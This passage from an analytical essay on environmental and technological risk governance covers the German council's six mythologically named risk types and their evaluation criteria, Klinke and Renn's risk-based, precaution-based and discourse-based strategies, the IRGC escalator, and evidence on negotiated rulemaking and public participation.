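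Stirling replies instead that his matrix does not classify knowledge as objectively better or worse, because how people regard a body of knowledge is always partly subjective. He also sees a role for the public in all four cells. Even in the risk cell, somebody must decide which options to compare and how to weigh an injury to a worker against one to a child.

Both replies work well if the typology is only an aid to thought, but less well once an agency attaches a procedure to each class, as the IRGC does. An official then has to decide whether a risk is disputed enough to justify a public debate, and she can't decide that just by knowing that the boundaries between classes are blurred.

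Another complaint about the term "wicked" is that writers now apply it to almost anything. Rittel and Webber are partly to blame, since they thought nearly all public policy issues were wicked. Hoppe criticises writers on government reform who use the word for any problem that crosses departmental boundaries. By that definition, putting a man on the moon would be extremely wicked, although the goal was clear and engineers could work out how to reach it. He argues that a problem is wicked in the original sense because it combines puzzlement with political conflict.

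Some scholars have tried to keep the word useful by rating problems as low, medium or high on complexity, uncertainty and disagreement about values, which are nearly the same three traits that the IRGC uses. The moon landing would rate high on complexity and low on disagreement, which removes the absurdity. Hoppe was not persuaded, and in 2019 he and the political scientist Nick Turnbull urged their colleagues to drop the concept. Hoppe (2017), in *Heuristics for practitioners of policy design*, argues that policy problems are definitions that committed people construct to persuade others, rather than objective properties of a situation. On this view, a problem's score would depend on whose definition the rater had accepted.

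## The German council's six risk types, 1998

The German council, the WBGU, paid more attention to the hazard itself than the policy typologies do, which sort problems mainly by what people know and what they agree on. For its 1998 report, it assessed each global environmental risk by how probable the damage was, how far it would spread, how long it would last, whether anyone could undo it and how strongly the public would react. Bundesregierung (2000), the German government's reply to the council, reprints the report in full.

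The council wanted a small number of types because it thought a single rule for every risk would ignore large differences between hazards and between the countries that face them. It also thought a separate strategy for every hazard would overwhelm regulators. Toxicologists already sorted the risks they studied into groups, and the council proposed doing the same for global environmental risks.

The council also thought that societies could no longer learn about the largest hazards, such as a halt of the Gulf Stream, by trial and error. The ancient Greeks ruined much of their soil by cutting down forests, but the damage stayed local.

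### Nine criteria

The council drew its criteria from surveys of experts and from research on how people perceive risk. According to Klinke and Renn, several countries, including Denmark, the Netherlands and Switzerland, already used or had proposed criteria of this kind.

| Criterion | Question |
|---|---|
| Extent of damage | How much harm could the hazard cause? |
| Probability | How likely is that harm? |
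| Incertitude | How much doubt remains about these two estimates? |
| Ubiquity | How widely would the damage spread? |
| Persistence | How long would it last? |
| Reversibility | Could people restore the earlier state, for example by replanting a forest or cleaning a lake? |
| Delay | How long after the triggering event would the damage appear? |
| Equity | Do the people who bear the risk also get the benefits? |
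| Mobilisation | How much conflict, fear or protest is the risk likely to cause? |

Incertitude is easy to confuse with probability. Two engineers may both put a dam's chance of failing at 1 in 10,000 a year, one based on decades of measurements on similar dams and the other as a guess. The probability is the same, but the incertitude is much higher for the guess.

The number of criteria varies between versions. Klinke and Renn list eight in their 1999 paper, because they treat perceived unfairness as part of mobilisation. They list equity separately in a 2002 journal article, *A New Approach to Risk Evaluation and Management*, which makes nine. The IRGC's 2005 account lists eight.

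The difference matters when people don't know they are being treated unfairly. If a factory pollutes a village well and the villagers don't know, nobody protests, so mobilisation is low. A regulator using the list of nine would still have to record that the villagers bear the risk while the factory's owners profit.

The council used research on perception without accepting the public's estimates. It thought laypeople were right to care about features such as irreversibility, which the usual calculations leave out, but it wanted scientists to rate each hazard on those features. It gave the example of the Brent Spar, a disused oil platform that Shell planned to sink. People boycotted Shell over possible pollution from a few thousand litres of oil, although ships were pumping about ten million tonnes into the sea every year without a similar reaction. Its opposite example was passive smoking,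 which it considered unacceptable even if most people weren't worried about it.

This division of labour works less well for mobilisation, which is about what people think of a risk. A scientist can measure how long a chemical stays in the soil without considering the neighbours' opinion of it.

### Normal, intermediate and intolerable areas

The council drew a graph with the extent of damage on one axis and probability on the other, and divided it into normal, middle and intolerable areas. Its examples are hydroelectric plants and household waste dumps for the normal area, dams and hazardous waste dumps for the middle area, and a collapse of the ocean circulation and a nuclear winter for the intolerable area. Klinke and Renn call the middle area "intermediate", while WBGU's *Categorization according to risk classes* (2000), a chapter of the report's English edition, uses "transitional".

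A risk counts as normal only if its probability and possible damage are fairly low and well understood, the damage is local, short-lived and largely reversible, and there is little potential for conflict. Doing badly on even one of these criteria is usually enough to move a risk into the intermediate area. For example, a chemical with a small expected loss doesn't count as normal if it would stay in the environment for generations.

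A risk becomes intolerable if it also offers little benefit, or if the product of probability and damage is extreme. The council wanted such risks reduced at once, by a ban or moratorium in the worst cases. The Bundesregierung allows an exception in its summary of the scheme where society agrees to accept the risk for the sake of the opportunities.

Where the intolerable area begins depends partly on benefit, although benefit is not one of the nine criteria. Two chemicals with identical profiles could end up in different areas if one treats a disease and the other only whitens shirts.

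The council wanted to move each risk into the normal area, where routine management is enough, rather than reduce it to zero. It expected most risks to be there already and suggested that governments might loosen some of the rules for them.

### Six types from Greek myth

If each of eight criteria can be high or low, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible profiles. Klinke, Renn and the council kept six. Klinke and Renn explain that many of the 256 have few or no real examples, and that some criteria tend to go together.

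| Type | Probability | Extent of damage | Other decisive feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damocles | Very low | Very high | None |
| Cyclops | Unknown | High | None |
| Pythia | Unknown | Unknown, but possibly high | None |
| Pandora | Unknown | Unknown, with only conjectures | Damage lasts for generations |
| Cassandra | Fairly high | Fairly high | Long delay |
| Medusa | Fairly low | Fairly low | Strong public reaction |

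The **Damocles** type is named after a man who had to eat at a king's banquet under a sword hanging from a thin thread. The thread never broke, but it could have at any moment. This type covers nuclear power plants, large chemical plants, dams and meteorite impacts. Scientists understand fairly well how such disasters happen and how rare they are. The council noted that people put much less pressure on governments over meteorites than over nuclear plants, although both combine a tiny probability with enormous damage.

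The **Cyclops** was a one-eyed giant who could see only one side of things. For this type of risk, scientists can estimate the maximum damage but not the probability. Sometimes the records are too short to reveal a pattern, as with many volcanoes and earthquakes. In other cases the probability depends on what people do, as with the spread of AIDS. The council also included early warning systems for nuclear weapons, which might report an attack that isn't happening. Klinke and Renn cite a study by a Frankfurt peace research institute that found considerable defects in Russia's system.

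**Pythia**, the priestess of the oracle at Delphi, told King Croesus that he would destroy a great empire if he attacked Persia, and he did not realise that she meant his own. With risks of this type, people have reason to fear serious damage but cannot estimate its size or probability. The council's examples include a self-reinforcing greenhouse effect, an unstable West Antarctic ice sheet, mad cow disease and its human form, and the release of certain genetically modified plants.

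**Pandora** brought a box of evils to earth, and once it was open, they spread everywhere and nobody could put them back. The main examples are persistent organic pollutants, such as the pesticide DDT, and chemicals that interfere with hormones. As with Pythia, nobody can estimate the damage or its probability, but the substance is already spreading and will remain for a long time.

**Cassandra** correctly warned the Trojans that the Greeks would win, and they ignored her. Cassandra risks are likely to cause serious damage, but so late that few people feel threatened. The council cited gradual climate change and the slow destabilisation of land ecosystems. It put these risks in the intolerable area and thought that regulators would already have acted if the damage were due sooner. Politicians who face an election every few years have little reason to deal with such distant damage.

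The **Medusa** type is named after the figure who turned people to stone when they looked at her and who, the council pointed out, never existed. The type's only example is electromagnetic fields. It assumes that the experts, who see little danger, are right and that the public overestimates it.

The council's overview has 21 examples, which are the risks it considered most important. Seven are of the Cyclops type, five of the Pythia type and two of the Pandora type, so 14 of the 21 have an unknown probability, and a regulator could not work out an expected loss for them.

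Climate change appears under three of the types. The council classes gradual warming as Cassandra, a collapse of the ocean circulation as Cyclops, and both self-reinforcing warming and the instability of the West Antarctic ice sheet as Pythia. A type therefore describes a particular way harm could come about, and a large subject such as climate or gene technology may fall under several types.

A hazard's risk type can also depend on where it is. The council listed floods under Cyclops only where information about their probability is missing or contradictory, and put natural disasters with well-known probabilities under Damocles. Schramm and Kieb (2013), in *Beispiele klimabedingter Risiken*, a paper on climate-related risks, describe the mapping system that German insurers have used since 2001 to calculate flood risk, which has data from more than 200 water authorities. Flood records for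 the river Lahn at Limburg go back to 1258. A large flood on the Lahn might therefore be a Damocles risk, while an equally large one on a river with no flood records would be a Cyclops risk.

Better data usually moves a risk towards Damocles, but a risk can also move the other way. Schramm and Kieb point out that climate change can alter familiar hazards in ways that past records don't capture. Eight centuries of flood records are a less reliable guide if rainfall patterns have changed.

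The scheme has also spread beyond environmental policy. In *Systemic Risks as Challenge for Policy Making in Risk Governance*, Klinke and Renn apply evaluation criteria and risk classes to risks whose effects extend far beyond the area where the harm begins.

### Three questions and a persistent chemical

The council arranged its procedure as a decision tree with three questions, meant for anyone who has to evaluate a risk, including the company that creates it.

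Before classifying a risk, people need good reason to suspect that the activity causes harm, knowledge of the possible damage, and at least a rough idea of its probability. If they don't know this much, the council advised them to proceed cautiously, limit the possible spread of damage, make the affected systems more robust, and look for early signs of trouble.

The second question is whether the risk belongs in the normal area. If it does, existing laws are usually sufficient and the procedure ends.

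The third question is which of the six types the risk belongs to. Each type has its own first priority. For example, the first priority for Damocles risks is to reduce the possible catastrophe, and for Pandora risks it is to find substitutes.

The council used a hypothetical chemical to show how a risk can change type. In the example, industry uses the chemical worldwide, it lasts a very long time, and there is good reason to suspect that it does irreversible harm. PFAS, the "forever chemicals" in some non-stick pans and firefighting foams, are similarly persistent.

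The invented chemical passes the first question because the suspicion is well founded. On the second question, its persistence alone keeps it out of the normal area. On the third, it belongs to the Pandora type because nobody can say how much damage it will do or how probable that damage is. Some of the possible results fall in the intolerable area.

The council strongly advised replacing or banning the chemical if research then confirmed the suspicion. If the damage will take decades to appear, politicians may be unwilling to ban the chemical, and the risk becomes a Cassandra. The first task in that case is to get governments and companies to take responsibility for the distant future.

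Suppose instead that the authorities confine the chemical to a small area. It no longer spreads around the world, but its effects are still unknown, so it moves from Pandora to Pythia. If further studies show that the possible damage is large, it moves to Cyclops, because the probability of that damage is still unknown. If the probability turns out to be low, the chemical becomes a Damocles risk. If it is high, the chemical should be banned or quickly replaced, unless a long delay before the damage occurs again makes it a Cassandra risk.

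At several points, technical measures may reduce the possible damage enough to bring the chemical into the normal area. If it remains a Damocles risk, society has to decide whether its benefits justify a small chance of catastrophe. Replacing the chemical may not end the process, because the new substance may bring its own risks.

Even a successful reduction may not convince the public, and the chemical can then become a Medusa risk for a time. The council compared this with the German dispute over Castor containers, which carry radioactive waste. Radiation had exceeded the limits at some points. The council thought the danger to health was small but the loss of trust was large enough to cause serious conflict. It recommended winning back trust and making the operators follow the rules.

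The example also shows a weakness in the tree. The first question in the council's diagram is whether the extent and probability of the risk are known. Someone who took this literally would answer no for the invented chemical, send it to the branch for unknown risks and never reach Pandora. Pythia would be just as hard to reach. The tree works only with the looser wording in the text, which allows for a well-founded suspicion and a rough estimate.

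Even the looser wording fits Pandora poorly, since Klinke and Renn describe both its probability and its damage as highly unknown to science. Choosing the wrong branch might not do much harm at first, because both call for more research and limits on the spread of damage. But a company would have good reason to prefer the branch for unknown risks, where it could continue cautiously, over Pandora, where the council's first priority was to replace the company's product.

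A hazard that nobody suspects doesn't get past the first question on either reading. The gases that damaged the ozone layer were once such a hazard. The council discussed how to avoid "future ozone holes" in a separate chapter on these cases.

### The council's dispute over modified plants

The council placed certain genetically modified plants under Pythia, but its members disagreed about how serious the risk was. Klinke and Renn's 2002 article describes how they made some progress by dividing uncertainty into four components.

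Variability consists of real differences between cases. Pollen from a modified crop may travel much further in a windy year than in a calm one. Measurement error comes from researchers' methods, as when a survey misses some of the hybrids growing beside a field. Indeterminacy is chance in the process itself, so two identical fields might produce different results. Lack of knowledge covers whatever nobody has studied, such as how a new gene would affect a wild plant after fifty years.

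These components call for different responses. Better instruments can reduce measurement error, and a longer study can reduce lack of knowledge. More research can describe variability and indeterminacy more accurately, but it can't eliminate real variation, such as differences in wind strength from year to year. The earlier paper by Klinke and Renn divides uncertainty more coarsely, into statistical uncertainty, genuine uncertainty and ignorance, and doesn't separate errors in the data from real differences between fields.

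Once the members had made these distinctions, they could agree on why they differed, but most kept their original judgements. Two people may accept that nobody has studied the effects over fifty years but disagree about how much missing evidence is acceptable. One may conclude that planting should wait, while the other may think that careful monitoring is enough.

This is an anecdote about a small group, told by two people who worked on the report, so it can't show how often the method would work elsewhere. It is still useful evidence because the conditions were so favourable, with scientists who knew each other, had time to talk and were working on a common set of criteria. If they largely kept their views, a regulator can hardly expect the same exercise to end a dispute between a seed company and its opponents.

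The council chose a type despite the disagreement. Pythia may have suited both sides, since they had to agree only that the probability and the damage were unknown. Damocles would have been harder to agree on because they would have needed a probability.

### Who decides what counts as high?

The council's overview of the types describes most probabilities and damages with words such as "high", "rather low" and "uncertain". It doesn't say how many deaths make damage high, or after how many years a substance counts as persistent. Such limits matter because a single bad result can take a risk out of the normal area. Without them, even the council's own examples are hard to classify. It called hydroelectric plants normal and dams intermediate, but many hydroelectric plants have a dam.

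Klinke and Renn say that who classifies a risk should depend on how far people agree. If nobody disputes the data, they think scientific advisers or agency specialists can classify the risk "almost automatically". If experts disagree, the advisers can pool the results of earlier studies or use a Delphi procedure, in which experts answer several rounds of questions and see each other's replies between rounds. If that fails, the advisers should set out the evidence and arguments of each side, and a political body should decide after discussion. If the public is also strongly opposed, citizens should take part.

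This is a reasonable way to handle disputed evidence, but it doesn't quite answer the question about limits. Two toxicologists may agree that a chemical lasts 15 years in soil and still have no scientific way to decide whether that is long. Undisputed data makes a classification automatic only after somebody has chosen the limits. Klinke and Renn partly acknowledge this when they write that classification is not a scientific task and should serve political decisions.

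For global risks, the council proposed a United Nations panel on risk assessment, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The panel would evaluate existing research without doing its own, and would be as independent as possible of governments, companies and pressure groups. It would choose the four or five most important policy fields and determine a safety margin for each, the zone still acceptable but close to the intolerable. Countries would then have a common standard, but scientists would be making a choice that Klinke and Renn leave to politicians when it is controversial.

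The council did not believe that science could settle how cautious a society should be. It described a gambler who looks only at the biggest prize, an anxious person who looks only at the worst loss, and a calculator who multiplies losses and gains by their probabilities. It wrote that all three can give good reasons for their behaviour. For public decisions about normal risks, it sided with the calculator, because a neutral attitude seemed fair to both the cautious and the bold. But people will still disagree about where the normal area ends. The anxious person will want it to be small, so that the calculator decides as little as possible, and the gambler will want it to be large.

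The German government welcomed the classification as helpful for setting priorities and promised to examine the council's individual recommendations. It did not address the question of limits in its general assessment of the scheme.

Mobilisation is the hardest criterion to set a limit for, because the people involved can change the score. A campaign against a power line can raise mobilisation without any new evidence of harm, and the risk may then leave the normal area. Under Klinke and Renn's procedure, strong public opposition also involves citizens in classifying the risk. The campaigners would then have a say in judging it, and the line's owner would have a reason to understate public concern.

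## Three strategies and four levels of discussion, 1999–2002

The German council had given each of its six risk types its own first priority. Between 1999 and 2002, Klinke and Renn simplified this by asking what makes a risk hard to manage. They settled on three challenges: complexity, uncertainty and ambiguity in the governance sense. The IRGC later based three of its four risk classes on these. Complexity and uncertainty often lead to ambiguity, but a well-understood risk can be ambiguous too. For example, most analysts agree that pesticide residues in food pose an extremely low risk, but many people demand strict rules.

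Each challenge has a matching strategy, and each strategy covers two of the council's types.

| Strategy | Challenge | WBGU risk types | Main actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-based | Complexity | Damocles, Cyclops | Reduce the possible disaster, find out the probability, prevent surprises |
| Precaution-based | Uncertainty | Pythia, Pandora | Contain the hazard, develop substitutes, improve knowledge |
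| Discourse-based | Ambiguity | Cassandra, Medusa | Raise awareness, build confidence, involve the public |

### Targets, containment and debate

A regulator who follows the risk-based strategy sets a safety target and looks for the cheapest way to meet it. Suppose she has €10 million, and crash barriers prevent one death per €1 million while better dam sensors prevent one per €5 million. The money would save ten lives on the roads or two below the dams, so she funds the barriers first. She may still spend some of it on the dams, because one failure could kill thousands.

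This kind of ranking needs sound estimates. In their 2002 article, Klinke and Renn argue that such ranking becomes counterproductive where indeterminacy or ignorance dominates. Suppose the regulator could also spend the €10 million on restricting a new pesticide, which might prevent a thousand deaths or none. She would have to guess whether to put the pesticide at the top of her list or at the bottom. If she enters zero for every effect that nobody has studied, the least-studied product will look the safest, and its maker will have a reason not to study it.

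Under the precaution-based strategy, the regulator judges the risk by features such as persistence and spread instead of an estimate of the total harm, and keeps the activity small enough to stop. Her tools are containment, close monitoring, substitutes and reversible decisions. *White Paper on Risk Governance* (Renn 2008), which the IRGC first published in 2005, describes the aim as "learning by restricted errors". She might allow the pesticide on twenty farms before allowing it on two thousand, and withdraw it if the bees on those twenty began to die.

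Renn also distinguishes robustness, which is protection against a known threat, from resilience, which is the ability to cope with an unknown one. Robustness often comes from a safety factor, a number by which regulators divide the dose that seems harmless. The factor is normally 10 to 100 for workers and 100 to 1,000 for the public. Regulators can't choose such a factor for a harm that nobody has identified, so for uncertain risks Renn recommends having several ways to get the same benefit, flexible responses and good emergency services.

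The discourse-based strategy is for disputes that better data and wider safety margins would not settle. Its tools include citizen panels, in which ordinary people hear evidence and recommend a policy, and mediation, in which a neutral person helps the parties look for terms they can all accept. A third tool is value-tree analysis, in which each group lists what it cares about, from broad aims such as health down to criteria specific enough to score the options, such as the amount of soot in the air. The organisers combine the lists into one tree, and any group can give a weight of zero to a criterion it considers irrelevant.

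Some of the types fit their strategies poorly. Klinke and Renn themselves want some precaution for Cyclops risks, whose probability is unknown. The task with Cassandra risks is to draw attention to distant damage, and they involve little conflict over values. The council assumed that the public was wrong about Medusa risks. An official who shares that assumption and opens a public debate is trying to reassure people, and the participants may notice that she has already decided what they should conclude.

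### The escalator

The three challenges also determine who should take part in the decision. The IRGC calls the resulting four-level scale the risk management escalator. More kinds of people take part at each higher level.

Simple risks stay at the lowest level, an internal discourse at the responsible agency. The IRGC calls this level an instrumental discourse and also includes enforcement staff, the companies involved and the people immediately exposed. The participants have no serious conflict to settle and only need to find the most efficient measure, for example when deciding how to fit safety devices in tall buildings. Renn warns that simple risks, such as car accidents, are not necessarily small. He also wants agencies to check simple risks regularly because many turn out to be less simple than they looked.

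Complex risks call for an epistemological discourse, in which experts debate disputed facts. The experts may come from universities, government, industry or campaign groups, but they must bring knowledge that the others lack. A beekeeper with thirty years of hive records could qualify even if the chairman of a pesticide company did not.

One method is the group Delphi, a face-to-face version of the Delphi procedure. The organisers divide the experts into groups of three or four, and each group estimates the risk. The groups whose estimates are furthest from the rest defend them before everyone, the organisers reshuffle the groups, and the experts estimate again. They stop when the estimates no longer change much, usually after three or four rounds. By then the experts may have a single estimate, or at least know why their estimates differ. If the remaining margin of error is wide, Renn advises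 treating the risk as uncertain.

Uncertain risks go to a reflective discourse, where officials and the main interest groups join the scientists. They must weigh too much protection, which may block a useful product, against too little, which may end in disaster. Renn says they must decide "how much uncertainty and ignorance" they will accept in exchange for a given benefit. Suitable methods include round tables, mixed advisory committees and negotiated rulemaking, in which the affected groups draft a regulation together.

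Ambiguous risks need a participatory discourse, which also includes members of the public who are only indirectly affected. The conflict is over values, and some people may see the question as one of lifestyle, or of what sort of future they want, rather than of risk. Methods include citizen juries, citizen advisory committees and consensus conferences. In a typical citizen jury, 20 to 25 people chosen at random hear witnesses for three to five days and then write recommendations.

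Some methods are assigned to more than one level. Klinke and Renn use mediation for participatory discourse, while Renn's later text places it one level lower. The IRGC lists consensus conferences for both complex and ambiguous risks because the term refers to two different kinds of event. In medicine, specialists meet to agree on a standard treatment, whereas in the Danish version a small group of lay people questions experts and politicians and then gives its own verdict.

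The Dutch risk researcher Marjolein van Asselt criticised the scheme as too rigid because it ties each class of risk to one form of discussion. Renn concedes that it is extremely simplified and offers it as general orientation rather than a strict recipe. However, he wants a screening panel to assign each risk to a class before the assessment begins.

### One incinerator, three forums

Klinke and Renn's main rule for using the escalator is not to send factual questions to citizen panels or value conflicts to expert panels. Citizens cannot determine by vote whether a chemical causes cancer. Toxicologists may be able to determine this, but they have no better claim than anyone else to decide which village should live with the risk. Renn divides the choice of safety measures in the same way. Ideally, experts supply the evidence on how well each measure works, and politicians with a mandate decide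 how much weight to give each criterion.

Suppose a town of 60,000 households plans to build a waste incinerator. The factual question is how much the smoke would add to the nearest residents' chance of cancer. The town convenes a group Delphi, and the experts' first estimates range from one in ten million to one in 100,000. After two rounds, they find that most of the gap comes from different assumptions about how many home-grown vegetables people eat. They check local gardens and agree on about one in a million, but there are too few studies for them to agree on the effect of the finest particles.

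The question of balance is whether to buy a second filter for extra protection against those particles. It would cost €12 million, or €10 a year per household for 20 years. Nobody can say how many illnesses the filter would prevent, or therefore whether it is worth the money. The town therefore asks a round table of the operator, residents' groups, doctors and the council. They might agree to install the filter now and review it after five years of measurements.

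The town gives citizen panels the value questions, which are whether it should burn its waste at all and which district should have the incinerator. If it had given these questions to the toxicologists instead, residents of the chosen district could fairly have objected that toxicology can't answer them.

The forums did not fully separate facts from values. In the forum for facts, the experts had to choose whether to calculate the risk for an average resident or for a keen gardener who eats home-grown vegetables every day, which is partly a decision about whom to protect. The order of the forums can matter too. If the citizens meet last and reject burning altogether, the town has wasted the money it spent on the other two discussions.

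A procedure that Renn and colleagues published in 1993 avoids some of this by starting with values. Interest groups first build a value tree, experts then rate each option against the tree's criteria in a group Delphi, and randomly chosen citizens weigh the results.

Organisers tried this approach on waste planning in the northern Black Forest from 1994 to 1996. A round table of regional groups used a value tree in planning how to reduce waste, then chose a technology for treating the rest. Ten panels, made up of 200 randomly selected residents of possible host communities, then looked for a site. All ten panels unanimously recommended a small, modern incinerator in the middle of the region's largest town. They wanted it to remind people to produce less waste, and to be near the politicians and the people who produced the most.

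This result is impressive because people in such disputes usually want the plant to go somewhere else. But usually only about 5 to 10% of the people invited to such panels take part, and those willing to spend several days discussing waste may be more public-spirited than their neighbours.

### Negotiated rules in court

Researchers have better evidence on negotiated rulemaking, one of the methods for the reflective level. An American agency normally drafts a regulation itself and then invites comments. In a negotiated rulemaking, it first brings together companies, campaigners and state officials to negotiate a draft, then publishes the result for comment as usual. Supporters promised faster rules and fewer lawsuits. In 1993 a federal review under Vice President Al Gore reported that negotiation had cut the share of Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules challenged in court from 80%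 to 20%.

Coglianese (1997), in *Assessing Consensus*, tested these promises on the negotiated rules that federal agencies had completed by the end of 1996. He found only 35, out of more than 47,000 final rules. Twelve came from the EPA, and opponents challenged six of them in court, a higher rate than for EPA rules overall. One of the six required cleaner petrol. The American Petroleum Institute sat on the committee that negotiated the rule but challenged it in court within ten days of its publication. An association of tank-truck companies, which had no seat on the committee, sued because the rule made its members liable for the fuel they carried.

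Coglianese also checked how long the rules took. An earlier comparison had found an average of 778 days for four negotiated EPA rules and 1,108 days for EPA rules in general, a saving of eleven months. When he included all twelve negotiated rules, the average rose to 1,013 days and the saving shrank to about three months. Even if the EPA had finished the three negotiated rules it was still working on at the end of 1996, the average would have been 1,129 days, with no saving. He counted from the public announcement, which favoured negotiation by leaving out months of preparation.

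With only twelve rules, a single one can change the result. The EPA's rule on leaks from chemical equipment took 1,823 days, and Congress amended the Clean Air Act while the agency was working on it. The other eleven average about 940 days, a saving of more than five months. Philip Harter, a lawyer and early advocate of negotiated rulemaking, raised this case among other objections. Coglianese answered that new laws must delay ordinary rules too. In a later reply to Harter, *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking* (2001), Coglianese still held that the promises "remain unfulfilled". That seems right for the large savings supporters advertised, but the figures are too few to show that negotiation makes rulemaking slower.

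Freeman and Langbein (2000), in *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit*, think that time and lawsuits are the wrong measures of negotiated rulemaking. They rely on a study in which Langbein and Cornelius Kerwin interviewed about 100 participants in eight negotiated EPA rules and about 50 in six ordinary ones. The negotiators reported learning more, getting better rules and being more satisfied, and the difference in satisfaction remained after the researchers allowed for how much each person thought their own organisation had gained. Business, environmental and government participants all rated their experience more highly than their counterparts in ordinary rulemaking did.

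The interviews also showed a drawback for small groups with little money, which found it harder to decide whether to take part and felt short of resources compared with large companies and state regulators. Freeman and Langbein found no sign that this gave big business the extra power over the result that critics had expected, since participants saw big business and the EPA as the most influential parties in both kinds of rulemaking.

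These findings are useful, but they come from people who took part. Freeman and Langbein define legitimacy as how acceptable a rule is to those who helped develop it, so a group like the tank-truck companies would not count. The sample may also make the method look better than it is, because Kerwin and Langbein left out a bitter negotiation over protecting farmworkers from pesticides when they had trouble finding the participants. In an early draft of their results, 85% of negotiators and 76% of participants in ordinary rulemaking thought the benefits of taking part at least equalled the costs, a difference that was not statistically significant.

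### Larger reviews

In 2008 a panel of the US National Research Council reviewed public participation in many kinds of environmental decisions. It drew on single cases, comparisons of many cases and research on how groups make decisions. One of the largest comparisons, by Thomas Beierle and Jerry Cayford, covered 239 American cases. The panel concluded that when agencies do participation well, it improves the quality and legitimacy of decisions and can increase trust, but that it may achieve none of this when they do it badly.

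The panel named practices that an agency can check in advance, such as a clear purpose, enough money and staff, and a commitment to use what the participants produce, so "when done well" means more than that the results were good.

In a newer study, published in 2023, Jens Newig and colleagues compared 305 cases and found that participation generally went with stronger environmental standards in the decisions, especially where people discussed the issues intensively and had real power over the outcome. Comparisons like this depend on which cases scholars chose to write up, and agencies may share power more readily when a dispute is already going well. Such comparisons support participation in general better than they support the escalator. To test the escalator, researchers would have to compare risks discussed at the level Klinke and Renn recommend with similar risks discussed at another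 level.

People also disagree about what participation is for. *Inclusive Risk Governance* (Renn and Schweizer, 2008) describes six schools of thought. Functionalists, for example, want better decisions and judge a process by what it produces. Members of the emancipatory school want to strengthen the poor and powerless, and would count a failed negotiation as a success if it left those groups better able to press their case in the next one.

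### Consensus and delay

Renn and Schweizer argue that deliberation can produce consensus but does not require it, and they distinguish several ways in which a discussion can end. They are replying to critics, who often say that if everyone has to agree, any participant can hold out, and the group ends up with the weakest measure, one that nobody minds.

In a true consensus, the participants find a new option that all of them prefer to the one they started with. Renn and Schweizer consider this the exception and say that, in their experience, disputes over sites more often end in a tolerated consensus. People who live near a planned incinerator, for example, still don't want it, but they accept that it serves the common good and decide not to block it. In a compromise, each side gives up part of its claim and settles for its second or third choice. The minimum outcome of a discussion is a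 consensus about dissent, in which everyone understands why they disagree. The group can then present two or three well-argued options for a parliament or a referendum to decide between.

This answer works well for a citizen panel that only advises. It works less well for negotiated rulemaking, where the committee exists to agree on a text and the early advocates thought consensus was crucial to success. Tolerated consensus is also hard for outsiders to verify, because residents who stop objecting may have accepted the moral case or may just be tired of meetings.

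The escalator is part of the defence against the charge of delay, because it reserves long public debates for the minority of risks that are ambiguous and leaves simple ones to agency staff. Advocates of negotiation add that early discussion brings out objections that would otherwise delay a rule later, although Coglianese's count of lawsuits gives this little support. Freeman and Langbein argue that when two procedures differ little in time and cost, the agency should choose the one that participants regard as more legitimate. Their argument does not help an agency that must decide within weeks, before a committee could meet.

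## The IRGC process and its two kinds of ambiguity, 2005–2017

The escalator is one part of a longer process, which Renn set out in the IRGC's 2005 white paper. In the first stage, pre-assessment, the parties establish what the problem is. Researchers then gather knowledge about the risk (appraisal), and assessors and managers judge how serious it is (characterisation and evaluation). In the last stage, managers choose measures and check whether they work. Communication goes on throughout. The IRGC published a shorter, revised account of the same process in 2017.

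Renn describes this order as logical rather than fixed. In a crisis, for example, managers may have to act before anyone has assessed the risk.

### Agreeing on the problem first

*A Framework of Adaptive Risk Governance for Urban Planning* (2013) describes the classic model of risk analysis as having only three parts: assessment, management and communication. An agency that follows this model can start measuring before anyone has asked whether it is measuring the right thing. The IRGC process therefore begins with framing, in which the parties compare what each regards as the risk.

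Renn calls risks mental constructs. The harm is real, but nobody can worry about everything that might go wrong, so societies study some dangers and ignore the rest. Groups also differ in which dangers they choose. With food, consumers may worry about artificial additives, manufacturers about germs that multiply because customers store food badly, and environmental groups about industrial farming. An agency that tests only additives has in effect adopted the consumers' view, and its results won't address the other two groups' concerns, however accurate they are.

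Renn thinks these groups can agree on what to study only if they share a goal, such as safe food, and accept that the hazard may affect it. He warns that people often mix up these two conditions. A manufacturer who says "additives are not the issue" might mean that additives are harmless, or that something else matters more.

The 2017 text uses the American mortgage crisis of 2007 as an example. According to IRGC, critics focused on the banks and failing regulation. A pre-assessment would have treated the danger as one to the whole economy, with causes that included political pressure to help poorer households buy homes and financial products that few people could understand. This is easier to say in hindsight, because before the crash the organisers of a pre-assessment would have had to invite and take seriously someone who already thought that home loans could bring down the economy.

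Pre-assessment has three other parts, including early warning and screening. Early warning depends on institutions as well as instruments. Renn's example is the Asian tsunami of 2004, when governments could have had a warning system but had not decided to install or use one. Screening determines how each risk should be handled. A minor risk may need only a short assessment. Renn also wants a panel to assign each risk's governance class at this stage.

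The last part is the choice of scientific conventions. Before toxicologists can test a chemical, somebody has to decide which effects count as harmful, which of them to look for, how to combine deaths and illnesses on one scale, and how to apply results from animals to people. Studies usually use high doses, but most people receive low ones, so assessors also need a formula to estimate the effects of low doses from the results at high doses.

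The formula used to extrapolate from high doses to low ones can affect a risk estimate more than the experimental data do. Suppose that 10% of rats develop tumours at a dose of 100 units, that people receive 0.1 units, a thousandth of that dose, and that people respond as rats do. From this one result, the estimated risk to people is 1 in 10,000 if risk rises in proportion to the dose, 1 in 10 million if it rises with the square of the dose, and zero if doses below 1 unit have no effect.

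Renn accepts that such conventions are partly subjective, but says they don't discredit the results. He wants managers and interested parties to know about the conventions and understand the reasons for them. A resident who learns that the official figure is 1 in 10 million can then ask what it would have been under the other formulas.

### Risk assessment and concern assessment

Appraisal has a technical half, risk assessment, and a social half. Risk assessment starts from a hazard, which is anything with the potential to do harm. A hazard becomes a risk only if something valuable is exposed and vulnerable to it. A chlorine tank is the same hazard in a desert as beside a school, but the risk is much greater beside the school.

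Assessors can estimate probabilities from past records of the same hazard, the combined failure rates of a system's components, experiments, health surveys, expert judgment or scenarios. Renn points out that these methods rely on past performance or on experiments. If conditions change in ways nobody can foresee, assessors will also be unsure of the probabilities themselves.

The social half, concern assessment, is the IRGC's most unusual addition. Social scientists and economists study what people fear, value and expect in connection with the risk. Renn includes it mainly because people act on their perceptions, whatever the experts have calculated. For example, many people worry less about sweets than about chemical additives, which are mostly harmless, because they believe they could give up sweets whenever they liked but can't control the additives. The word "incineration" makes people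 think of dioxins, a group of highly toxic chemicals, even if the plant could not release any.

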